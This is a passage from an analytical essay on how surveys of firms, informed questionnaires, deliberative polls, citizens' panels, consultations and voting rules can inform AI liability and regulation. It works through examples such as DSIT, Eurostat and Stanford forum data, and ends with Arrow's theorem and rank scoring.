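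A rule must also be workable in court. Researchers can stipulate in a vignette that the software failed to recognise a pedestrian, but a real victim would have to prove it, perhaps with records that only the manufacturer holds. The German commission anticipated part of this problem. According to iMOVE's summary of its rules, it must always be clear whether the human or the computer is responsible for driving, and this must be recorded. Strict liability reduces the need to prove fault, but it can make companies pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, and the cost may delay cars that are safer than human drivers.

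Lay judgements can still help lawmakers see where a rule is likely to cause resentment, and they are more directly relevant where a legal test refers to what the public expects. Surveys meant to inform the choice of a liability rule would be more useful if their vignettes described two rules and, for each, who pays, how long victims wait for compensation and how many accidents it prevents. Respondents could then choose between the rules instead of dividing up the blame for a single crash.

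## Surveys of organisations that adopt AI

A liability rule would bind the companies that build and use AI, so governments survey companies as well as citizens. Researchers have to decide which firms to call, which employee should answer for each firm, and how much weight to give a bakery's answer relative to a bank's.

### From a list of firms to a percentage

Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues (2020) describe an early survey of firms' use of AI in *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*. Ipsos telephoned 9,640 firms in 30 European countries between January and March 2020. The European Commission paid for the survey and said it would help shape future AI policy.

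National statistical offices can sample firms from official business registers. Ipsos needed one source for 30 countries and used Orbis, a commercial database that covers large companies better than small ones. Ipsos left out firms with fewer than five employees because they are so numerous that they could have dominated the results.

Researchers usually divide such a list into strata (groups of firms of similar size and often in the same sector) and sample each one separately, because otherwise they would reach hardly any large firms. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses in spring 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, 318 of these businesses had at least 250 employees, whereas a sample in proportion to the business population would have had about 62. Weighting corrected this imbalance by counting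 each large firm, on average, as about 0.2 of a firm and each firm with five to nine employees as about 1.3. This lowered the share of firms using AI from 20% to 16%.

Those weights count every firm in the population equally, but researchers could also weight firms by the number of people they employ. For example, a population might contain 900 small firms with 10 workers each and 100 large firms with 500 each, where 20% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones want stricter liability rules for AI. A researcher interviews 100 firms of each size and gets answers that match these shares.

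| What counts equally | Calculation | Support for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Each interview | (20 + 60) ÷ 200 | 40% |
| Each firm | (180 + 60) ÷ 1,000 | 24% |
| Each worker | (1,800 + 30,000) ÷ 59,000 | 54% |

The 40% depends only on how many firms of each size the researcher chose to interview, so it is not useful. The 24% is the share of firms that want stricter rules, which a government would need to predict how many firms will welcome a new law. The 54% is the share of workers whose employer wants stricter rules. It would be wrong to report it as the share of workers who want them, because nobody asked the workers. Neither the 24% nor the 54% reflects the number of people outside each firm who are affected by its AI. For example, a company with ten employees may run software that assesses a million loan applicants.

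### What counts as using AI

Kazakova and colleagues found that 42% of EU firms used AI in 2020. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the figure at 7.7% in 2021 and 20% in 2025. AI use is unlikely to have fallen that far within a year, so the two surveys probably measured different things.

Non-response cannot easily explain the gap. Only 7% of the firms in Ipsos's sample took part, and firms that used AI may have been more willing to do so. But for non-response to raise a true figure of 7.7% to 42%, AI users would have to be almost nine times as likely to take part as other firms.

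The questions probably made more difference. Ipsos's interviewers read out ten applications, such as fraud detection and process optimisation, and a firm that used any of them counted as an adopter. No single application was used by more than 13% of firms. A long list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget, but it also gives them more chances to say yes by mistake. If people at firms without AI wrongly say yes to each application 2% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, 18% of those firms will look like adopters (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Such mistakes are easy to make because, although interviewers asked people to leave out forecasts based on classical statistics, a manager may not know which method the firm's software uses.

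Eurostat also uses a list of technologies, but according to its method notes for 2024, it surveys only firms with at least ten workers and excludes finance, education and health care, all of which Ipsos included.

A Eurobarometer survey, part of the EU's regular polling, produced the figure of 42% again in October 2026, this time for small, medium-sized and somewhat larger "mid-cap" companies. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) explains that the new figure also covers algorithmic management, meaning digital systems that help managers organise staff, which need not use AI. The matching figures therefore do not show that AI use stood still for six years.

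Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which would miss an office that uses it only to draft emails. The Bureau then began asking about "any business function". Over the next six months, between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Any difference from earlier years' figures would reflect both the growth of AI and the change of question.

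Results also depend on what counts as one firm. Suppose a retail group has ten legally separate companies, and only the one that runs the website uses AI. If researchers count the companies separately, 10% of them use AI, but if they count the group as one enterprise, the whole group is an adopter. Ipsos called only headquarters but did not otherwise combine related companies, so a multinational could appear once in each country. Germany's statistical office, Destatis, changed its definition of a firm in 2025 to match the EU's. Its *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* puts adoption at 37% for 2026, and some of the difference from years before 2025 may come from the new definition.

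### Consultancy and trade surveys

Surveys by companies that sell advice or training often find much more AI use. In 2020, the technology publisher O'Reilly reported that 85% of respondents' organisations were using or evaluating AI, although about a third were only evaluating it (Data Centre Solutions' *85% of organisations are evaluating or using artificial intelligence in production*). In a later survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 78% of respondents said their employers used AI in at least one business function. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* cites that figure while asking the Census Bureau for better data.

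McKinsey's figure of 78% is about four times the Census Bureau's. A larger share of big companies in McKinsey's sample would explain only part of the difference, because even among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census Bureau found that only 37% used AI. McKinsey's respondents may work for companies much larger than that, where one team using AI is enough for the respondent to answer yes. People who answer a consultancy's questions about AI are also probably more interested in it than most managers. Such surveys can still describe what well-resourced companies are doing, but they are poor evidence of what businesses in general think about a law that would also apply to small firms.

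A change in who responds to a survey can also look like a change in adoption. *AI Survey 2026* (2026), by Luxembourg's business federation FEDIL, reports rising adoption. It also reports that more small companies took part than in the previous survey, that manufacturing's share of respondents fell by ten points, and that the share of technology and other service companies rose. More small firms would normally lower the adoption figure and more technology firms would raise it, so the trend is hard to interpret unless the results are weighted by company size and sector.

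### What firms say about the law

Most of these surveys ask about law as an obstacle to using AI. Ipsos asked firms whether each of eight external obstacles applied to them and, if so, whether it was a major challenge, a minor one or none at all. About 19% of all firms found liability for damage a major challenge. Kazakova and colleagues' abstract gives the figure as 33%, which is the share among the 59% of firms that said the issue applied to them.

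Other surveys have the same problem. DSIT asked firms what had prevented them from adopting AI, then how significant each barrier was. Its summary calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier, at 80%, but only the 22% of firms that had mentioned such concerns rated them. Eurostat's question about reasons for not using AI went to an even smaller group. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI) points out that it covers only the 11.1% of EU firms that had considered using AI. These must be firms that had considered AI but were not using it, since 20% of firms already used it.

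The last column below multiplies the two before it to give a share of all firms.

| Survey and obstacle | Firms that rated it or gave reasons | Of these, share reporting the obstacle | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakova and colleagues: strict standards for data exchange | 77% | 33% (major) | 25% |
| Kazakova and colleagues: need for new laws or regulation | 69% | 29% (major) | 20% |
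| Kazakova and colleagues: liability for damage | 59% | 33% (major) | 19% |
| DSIT: no use for AI identified | 71% | 62% (significant) | 44% |
| DSIT: unclear or uncertain regulation | 28% | 72% (significant) | 20% |
| DSIT: ethical concerns | 22% | 80% (significant) | 18% |
| BCCI (Eurostat data): unclear legal consequences | 11.1% | 54% | 6% |

In Eurostat's survey, legal uncertainty is a common reason for not using AI among firms that considered it, but most other firms never considered using AI. Euronews (2026) describes legal uncertainty as one of the main barriers "among European businesses" and mentions the EU's plans to simplify its AI and data rules. Its description could easily be misread as applying to all firms.

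These surveys also do not show what firms want the law to be. A firm that calls liability an obstacle may think the rules are too strict, or may not know what they are. Its view of liability also depends on whether it develops AI or buys it. Of the firms that used AI in 2020, 59% had bought ready-made systems. A buyer might welcome a strict liability rule if the developer had to pay, while the developer would oppose it. The phrase "need for new laws or regulation" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a missing rule that a firm would welcome or a future one that it fears.

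DSIT's 100 follow-up interviews suggest that many firms want more guidance from the law. A manager at a retail company complained that there "really isn't any" government regulation of AI. Others said that clear rules would make AI more appealing by offering protection if something went wrong. These firms' concern about "unclear regulation" was therefore not a request for deregulation.

Surveying only adopters would miss firms that the law has kept from using AI. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, about 28% of all firms planning to adopt AI reported liability as a major challenge, compared with 25% of all adopters and 15% of all firms with no plans to adopt. Fear of liability may have delayed the firms that were still planning, or adopters may have learned the problem was smaller than they expected. Ipsos also asked adopters what they had experienced but asked the other firms what they saw as a barrier,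 so the comparison is between experience and expectation.

### One employee answering for a firm

DSIT's interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, who may know which systems the firm has bought but not which chatbots its staff use on their own. DSIT acknowledges that its survey cannot measure this "shadow" use, and workers' own reports suggest that it is large. In firms that used AI, an average of 30% of staff used it. Even if every British worker were at a large firm, where adoption was 36%, this would mean that about 11% of workers used AI (0.36 × 30%). Yet around 36% of UK workers reported using generative AI for their jobs in 2026, according to research cited by the ONS, the UK's statistics office. Some of the gap must come from growth in AI use over the intervening year, and DSIT's survey excluded most of the public sector, but unreported use probably accounts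 for part of it.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a new supplement to the US Census Bureau's business survey to study AI use in business functions and workers' tasks as well as in whole firms.

A firm's answer to a question about law may also depend on who responds, because its lawyers and engineers may disagree. Suppose researchers interview the technology manager and the legal adviser at each of 100 firms. Both call the law unclear at 15 firms, only the technology manager does at 25, and only the legal adviser does at 10. A survey of technology managers would report 40% and a survey of legal advisers 25%, although at least one of the two finds the law unclear at half the firms. DSIT's figure of 28% comes from technology managers, some of whom may never have read the relevant law. Even the best-informed employee may know little about AI. The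 respondent from a large Welsh retailer said they probably knew more about AI than anyone else in the business, but still didn't know what products were available.

Firms may also describe their safeguards too favourably. In DSIT's survey, 67% of firms using AI reported "significant" human input or checking, and only 2% reported none. In the follow-up interviews, however, only a few firms had a set procedure for checking AI output. Most left checking to the employee who had used the tool, and very few had any policy on responsible use. This does not prove that firms exaggerated, since someone who proofreads a blog post written by ChatGPT may honestly call that significant checking. But a firm that reports significant checking may have no set procedure for it.

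In the Eurobarometer survey, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions. That would be true even if a manager spent ten minutes approving 200 shift changes suggested by software, or three seconds on each. To find out whether human review makes a difference, researchers would need records of how often managers reject the software's suggestions and whether they are right to do so.

Low response rates add to the doubt about all these figures. DSIT's interviewers called 38,983 businesses and completed interviews with 9% of them. Another 7% refused, and the interviewers never made direct contact with more than half. Both DSIT and Ipsos found in early tests that firms were less willing to take part when the introduction mentioned AI, so both decided to mention only technology. The questionnaire printed in Kazakova and colleagues' report still mentions AI in its opening lines, so it is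 unclear which introduction firms heard. If AI users were twice as likely to take part as other firms, the true figure behind DSIT's 16% would be about 9%, and weighting by size and sector would not correct the error.

### Knowledge and interests

Firms are a good source of evidence on matters they deal with directly. They know what it costs to keep records of an AI system's decisions, whether a supplier will explain how its product works, and where they cannot tell what the law requires. An architecture practice in DSIT's study asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. That question is more useful to lawmakers than a percentage, because it identifies a specific gap that a lawyer can investigate.

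A firm may know the costs of AI, but it is not a neutral judge of who should bear them. In the Eurobarometer survey, 36% of the companies interviewed used AI or algorithmic management to monitor performance and productivity. Closer monitoring benefits the company, but its staff bear much of the stress. The European Trade Union Confederation's *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive* reports that 72% of respondents in an EU poll thought it important to have rules limiting automated monitoring of employees, and 74% wanted rules prohibiting fully automated decisions. The confederation has an interest too, and the poll questions mentioned no drawbacks. Still, a survey of managers alone would leave out the people whose work the software monitors.

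Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers should be able to bargain over algorithmic management systems before employers introduce them. They note that software can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. The article's summary contrasts the nearly half of employers who distrust AI for staffing decisions with the 42% who "already use it". The 42% covers every use of AI and algorithmic management, including customer service, so the two groups may not overlap at all. Even if they do, a company is not being hypocritical if it uses AI to answer customers but refuses to let it choose whom to dismiss.

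Their case for bargaining doesn't depend on that contrast, because they also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms. Consulting the workers there preserved the productivity gains from AI and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to show that this would happen generally, but the experiment is evidence against the assumption that protecting workers must make AI less useful to employers.

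### When an obstacle is a reason to change the law

Suppose 20% of firms say that unclear regulation stops them from using AI. This supports changing the law only if the law itself is unclear, rather than just unfamiliar to the respondents. If the rules are clear but few managers know them, guidance would be a better remedy. A survey can help to separate these two cases by testing what respondents know. One aim of DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), for example, was to find out how well businesses understand the rules on data.

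A firm's report of an obstacle is weak evidence that the obstacle prevents adoption, because firms often discover a legal problem through using AI. Kazakova and colleagues found that adopters were more likely than firms with no plans to adopt to say that strict data standards applied to them (83% compared with 72%). Among UK firms with no plans to use AI, 81% said they had found no use for it, so clearer law would do little to make most of them adopt it.

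Differences within the EU support the same conclusion. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI but only 5.2% of Romanian ones, although the main EU laws on AI and data apply in both countries. Common rules cannot explain this eightfold difference by themselves, though they could still reduce adoption everywhere. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes Europe's lag behind the United States mainly to scarce capital and skills, and only partly to regulation. Its evidence on capital concerns investment in AI companies, which does little to explain why a furniture maker doesn't use AI. The skills explanation has better support, since 70% of the firms that answered Eurostat's question about reasons for not using AI mentioned a lack of expertise.

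Even a law that does prevent firms from using AI may be working as intended. If data protection law stops a clinic from giving patients' records to a software company, the clinic will truthfully report an obstacle, but its patients may want that protection. When the law is unclear, a government can clarify it by adding to firms' duties or by reducing them. Strict liability for developers would remove the uncertainty, and so would a rule that developers are never liable. EUbusiness reports that the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act is meant both to give companies more clarity and to protect workers better.

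To decide whether to remove an obstacle, lawmakers have to compare its costs with the harm it prevents. Suppose a rule makes employers have a person review every job application that an AI system rejects. The rule costs 1,000 firms €5,000 each a year, or €5 million in total. If it prevents 2,000 wrongful rejections a year, each one prevented costs €2,500. Firms can report what they spend, and applicants can describe how a wrongful rejection harms them, but neither group is likely to know how many wrongful rejections the rule prevents. Finding that out would take an audit of the applications.

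## Surveys taken after information and discussion

If an audit showed how many wrongful rejections human review prevents, researchers could tell people the figure and then ask whether they want a rule requiring review. Someone who favours review in an ordinary poll might change their mind on learning how much it costs to prevent each wrongful rejection, or might think the cost justified. Most surveys can't show which, because they only record what people think now.

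Many people who answer surveys about AI know little about it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 US adults, found that 31% had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Some people make up an opinion when a pollster asks for one. There is also a moral argument for informing people first. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. Perhaps, then, a norm should rest on considered opinion, meaning what people would think after hearing the main facts and arguments.

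### A questionnaire that argues both sides

The Maryland researchers recruited from several opt-in panels in July and August 2025, with a response rate of 7.9%. Their questionnaire, which took about 20 minutes, gave some background on AI and then presented a series of proposed policies. One would require AI systems that make important decisions, for example about loans, jobs or medical cover, to pass tests before use. Respondents read five arguments for this proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each was. They then rated the proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable) and said whether they favoured it.

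Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for testing at least somewhat convincing, and 59% to 69% said the same of each argument against. The first argument for testing convinced 83% and the first against convinced 60%, so at least 43% must have found both at least somewhat convincing. They may have seen merit in both, or agreed with whatever they read. In the end, 79% favoured testing, although at least nine percentage points of that support came from people who rated it no better than "just tolerable". Support was also high for government audits of AI systems already in use (78%), labels on deepfakes (80%) and a treaty banning weapons that can fire without a human decision (74%).

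Republicans favoured testing slightly more than Democrats did (84% to 81%), while in Annenberg's poll Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that the government had done too little. The arguments may have brought the parties together, but Republicans may also like this policy more than regulation in general. The Program for Public Consultation did not ask for opinions before presenting the arguments and had no control group, so its survey cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Giving a random half of the sample the proposals without the arguments would have tested this.

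The choice and order of arguments could also have influenced the results. Supporters of each policy always went first, and supporters of the weapons treaty also went last. On testing, supporters described specific cases, such as a system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while opponents mostly made general points about innovation and bureaucracy.

### The Stanford deliberative polls

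In a deliberative poll, people also discuss the arguments with one another and question experts. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by James Fishkin, has run several such polls on AI with Meta. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one from October 2023 about how chatbots should behave.

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, whose members would answer the same questions twice without attending. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) took part, and 1,108 (74%) of the controls completed both surveys.

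Participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, on the advantages and drawbacks of each proposal. Over a weekend they met by video in small groups and drew up questions for panels of experts. Software moderated the groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members to talk and intervening if anyone was rude.

In November 2025, the lab and Meta used a similar format to have 319 Americans discuss glasses that have built-in AI and can record what the wearer sees (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The table shows how support changed among US participants in the two forums. The last column gives the change in the share who answered "don't know".

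| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change (points) | Change in "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | 44% | 34% | −9.7 | −6.5 |
| Chatbots may use them if users know and can delete them | 67% | 78% | +10.7 | −8.1 |
| Chatbots should say that they are bots in every answer | 34% | 19% | −14.5 | −1.0 |
| Chatbots may use people's online activity with permission | 68% | 71% | +2.9 | −0.2 |
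| Glasses should record only when the wearer tells them to | 73% | 86% | +13.0 | −8.1 |
| Workplaces and schools should set their own rules for glasses | 63% | 80% | +17.7 | −4.9 |
| There should be no rules for glasses in public | 36% | 24% | −11.5 | −7.9 |
| Governments should decide how people use glasses in public | 32% | 39% | +7.3 | −7.4 |
| Companies should decide how people use glasses in public | 23% | 24% | +1.2 | −7.6 |

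Some of these gains may not involve anyone changing sides. Support for government rules on glasses rose by 7.3 points while "don't know" fell by 7.4, so the whole gain could have come from people who had no opinion before. The proposal's average rating on a scale from 0 to 10 hardly changed. The increase in support for workplaces and schools setting their own rules is better evidence that people changed sides, because opposition also fell by 12 points.

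People may also change their answers because they are asked twice or because of the news, so a control group is useful. American participants' average rating for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, while the control group's fell by 0.37. The effect of deliberation is the difference, about −0.6 points, so more than a third of the drop would probably have happened without it.

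Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of the 144 results, 30 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but for most, any change was too small to detect in samples of this size. The clearest changes were about the use of past conversations. In three of the four countries, participants turned against using them secretly and became more favourable to using them if people knew about it and could delete them.

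Other forums have covered AI agents. In October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in one, and about 1,000 others served as controls. CDDRL reports that participants wanted to choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than have this on by default. A year later, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies joined a forum of 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve the final action.

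These forums were mostly about product design. The lab dealt with legislation more directly in October 2025, when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67, respectively. Even a random sample of 52 people would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado group could reveal only large differences.

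### Panels that write recommendations

A citizens' panel, also called a citizens' assembly or jury, writes its own proposals. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Organisers choose about 100 people by a lottery that balances the group on characteristics such as age and gender. An advisory group selects the learning materials and the first speakers, but participants can ask to hear from others. Moderators help participants discuss the evidence and draft recommendations. The final report contains the recommendations that a majority supports.

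Panels can raise ideas that a questionnaire would have left out. The RSA (2019) describes a British citizens' jury on automated decisions whose members worried that AI used in recruitment would be biased and hard to scrutinise. Some wanted an outside auditor to set and enforce guidelines for employers. Researchers can then test such an idea on a larger sample, as the Maryland questionnaire did with government audits.

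The SIENNA project held day-long citizen workshops alongside its telephone survey. Kantar's *SIENNA D4.6* (2019) reports on the 253 participants, who came from France, Germany, Greece, Poland and Spain and included at least ten people from vulnerable groups in each country. One two-hour session covered AI, robots, drones and self-driving cars, with about half an hour for each. Participants shared their hopes and concerns but only early ideas about safeguards, and Kantar describes the results as a starting point for further research.

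Panels mainly produce a text, so their organisers often don't measure how opinions change. A December 2024 workshop on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public participation in lawmaking, did measure this. Only 30% of participants changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, while average opinion on another statement moved from slight disagreement to clear agreement (*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025)). Some of these changes might have happened without the discussion, since opinions also changed in Stanford's control group.

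### Who attends and who chooses the materials

People willing to spend a weekend discussing AI may differ from other people. Of those YouGov interviewed for the chatbot forum, 9% took part, and about 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. A year later, 29% of the Sentience Institute's Ipsos sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. The questions differed, but the forum probably attracted people with more experience of AI than most.

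Chang and colleagues reply that participants and controls had similar opinions at the start, and say their results generalise to each country's population. But the controls had also said they were interested in taking part, so their similarity to the participants is not evidence about the roughly 10,900 people who were not interested. Comparing participants with everyone YouGov first interviewed would be a better test. In Germany, even participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum, when chance would produce about two such differences. One likely reason is that most of those invited did not attend, while most controls completed both surveys.

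Citizens' panels have the same problem. *Federated Assemblies* (2024) notes that volunteers are usually so unrepresentative that organisers need more than a simple lottery to get a balanced group. Dropouts can then unbalance it again. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), Assos, Baharav and colleagues use past data to predict who will drop out and choose substitutes accordingly. On data from real assemblies, their method kept the group more representative than current practice, with fewer substitutes. But, like quotas, it can only balance characteristics that organisers record.

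The organisers also decide what people discuss. Meta chose the countries for the chatbot forum, and the three proposals about recording in the glasses forum did not include a complete ban on recording. Advocates of deliberative polling point to outside scrutiny and participants' own questions for the experts as safeguards. For the 2025 forum on AI agents, academics and nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials.

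The results give some support to this reply. Participants turned against the secret use of their conversations, a change that a company hoping to collect more data would be unlikely to want. However, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national groups between 2023 and 2025, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned about real benefits, or the briefings may have been too favourable. Organisers could investigate this by randomly assigning groups to briefings written by different teams.

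### Polarisation and persuasive speakers

Discussion can also make people more extreme, especially if they already agree with one another. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 studies, of which about half found more polarisation after deliberation and half found less. In the paper's own analysis of Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, disagreement among participants grew on some questions and shrank on others, while the controls' opinions consistently moved closer together.

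They also measured whether people changed places relative to one another, using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, its formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion. If each adds one point, τ is 1, because their order has not changed. If the first person's rating rises above the second's but stays below the third's, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is 1/3. Participants had a lower τ than controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

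Goyal and colleagues see this reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting towards the average. But it could also happen because people deferred to confident speakers. If one group followed an enthusiast and another a sceptic, members of the two groups would change places even if nobody had weighed an argument.

Better evidence comes from a 2021 forum with 617 participants in 116 groups. Groups in which people expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the link was stronger where speakers backed up their views with examples and anecdotes. New information did not strengthen the link in the same way. This suggests that justification matters, but confident speakers may tell more anecdotes and persuade people through their confidence, and nobody randomly varied the quality of the arguments. The Stanford software limits each turn to 45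 seconds, which reduces how much one person can dominate.

### Whose opinion the result represents

After the glasses forum, 80% of participants wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules. A government could not say that 80% of Americans want this, because almost none of them have attended such a forum. Advocates reply that the figure shows what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity. It is a good estimate of that only if people who stayed away would have reacted like those who came. Even then, a government must apply the policy to people who have not heard the arguments and may resent it. Publishing participants' opinions from before and after the discussion, along with their reasons, would at least show how much the government has to explain.

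AI simulations of discussion cannot yet replace discussion among real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used records from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. AI agents based on real participants read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in 83 groups of six, but they reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

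### Open consultations

Governments often invite comments from anyone who wants to send them. The European Commission did this between February and June 2020, after publishing a white paper on how to regulate AI. It received 1,215 contributions: 406 from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society organisations, 152 from academic institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. Of the total, 22 came from trade unions, one for every 16 from companies and business associations.

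Of those who responded, 42% wanted new legislation on AI, another 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and 3% thought current law was sufficient. These percentages are almost no evidence of public opinion, because fewer than one in a million EU residents responded as citizens, all of whom chose to take part. Organisations can take part more easily because they can pay staff to follow policy and write responses. It also makes little sense to count contributions equally when one comes from a single person and another from a union with a million members.

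Consultations are more useful for the content of the responses than for how many make the same point. A medical device maker can explain how a proposed duty would overlap with existing safety rules, which a random sample of citizens probably would not notice. The Commission needs only one such comment to learn of the problem, however many companies repeat it.

| Method | Representativeness | Depth | Cost | What it can support |
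|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off web survey | Fairly good with random recruitment, uncertain with opt-in panels | A few minutes, usually with little information | Low | An estimate of what people think now |
| Informed questionnaire | Depends on the panel | About 20 minutes of arguments, without discussion | Low to moderate | An estimate of support after people hear objections |
| Deliberative poll | Weakened by low attendance | Often a weekend of discussion with experts | High | Participants' considered opinions and, with controls, what changed them |
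| Citizens' panel | Balanced on a few characteristics, but small | One or more days, with participants drafting proposals | High | New proposals and the reasons for them |
| Open consultation | Poor, because participants select themselves | From one-line comments to detailed legal analysis | Low for the government | Finding legal gaps, practical problems and objections |

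## Combining divided answers into a rule

A government usually ends up with a table of percentages, whichever method it uses to collect opinions. The table may show that 90% of people value privacy and 85% value accuracy, but a bank can't tell from those figures what its AI system should do when the two conflict.

Suppose a regulator has to decide which of three aims such a system should put first, and the public consists of three groups.

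| Group | Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Privacy | Accuracy | Fairness |
| B | 35% | Accuracy | Fairness | Privacy |
| C | 25% | Fairness | Privacy | Accuracy |

Privacy beats accuracy by 65% to 35%, because groups A and C prefer it. Accuracy beats fairness by 75% to 25%, and fairness beats privacy by 60% to 40%. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever aim the regulator picks, a majority would prefer another. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, call this a majority cycle.

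Voting in stages would produce a winner, but the order of the votes would determine it. Whichever of privacy, accuracy and fairness is left out of the first vote wins the second. For example, if people first choose between privacy and accuracy, the winner then loses to fairness.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such defect. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the conditions Arrow wanted a method to meet:

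- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. One particular person's preferences then always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

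Rank scoring, also called the Borda count, fails the last condition. With three options, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Per 100 people in the example, accuracy gets 110 points, privacy 105 and fairness 85, so accuracy ranks above privacy. But if the regulator drops fairness from the list, privacy beats accuracy by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed how they rank the two.

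Some methods can still be better than others, despite the theorem. It covers rankings, so it does not directly apply to ratings, which also record how strongly people feel. It also assumes that a method must handle every possible set of rankings, but real opinions may be more orderly. For example, if the options run from light to strict regulation, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal, majority cycles cannot occur.

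Conitzer and colleagues conclude that independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition to relax. This leaves many methods to choose from, and they can give different results. In the paper's example, 23 voters rank three options, and three established methods each produce a different winner.

### What each rule does to an intense minority

Imagine that 70% of adults mildly favour a proposal to let hospitals train AI on patients' records without asking the patients. They rate it 6 out of 10, where 5 is neutral. The other 30% strongly oppose it and rate it 0.

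One rule in the table requires support across opposed groups. It comes from Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Polis groups participants with similar voting patterns, then multiplies the groups' agreement rates for each statement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) calls the result group-aware consensus. In this example, the two groups are supporters and opponents.

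| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70% to 30% | Allowed |
| Rank scoring, with two options | 70 points to 30 | Allowed |
| Median rating | The middle person's rating is 6 | Allowed |
| Average rating | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 | Not allowed |
| Group-aware consensus | 100% × 0% = 0 | Not allowed |

Unlike a majority vote, an average of ratings reflects how much people care. This helps a minority with strong views, but only if everyone uses the scale honestly and in the same way. If every supporter exaggerated by answering 10, the average would rise to 7 and the proposal would pass. Conitzer and colleagues give a smaller example, in which three people's true ratings are 3, 6 and 6. By answering 0 instead of 3, the first person lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. The median would stay at 6, so they would gain nothing by exaggerating. However,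 the median also doesn't show how strongly the minority objects.

Rank scoring can help a minority if the list includes a compromise, such as using records only with patients' consent. Suppose the 70% rank free use first, consent second and a ban last, while the 30% rank consent first, a ban second and free use last. Free use wins by 140 points to 130. If the researchers split the ban into two nearly identical versions, which everyone ranks next to each other in the same order, consent wins by 230 to 210. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want rules whose results don't change when near-copies are added, especially for chatbots, whose possible responses are often very similar.

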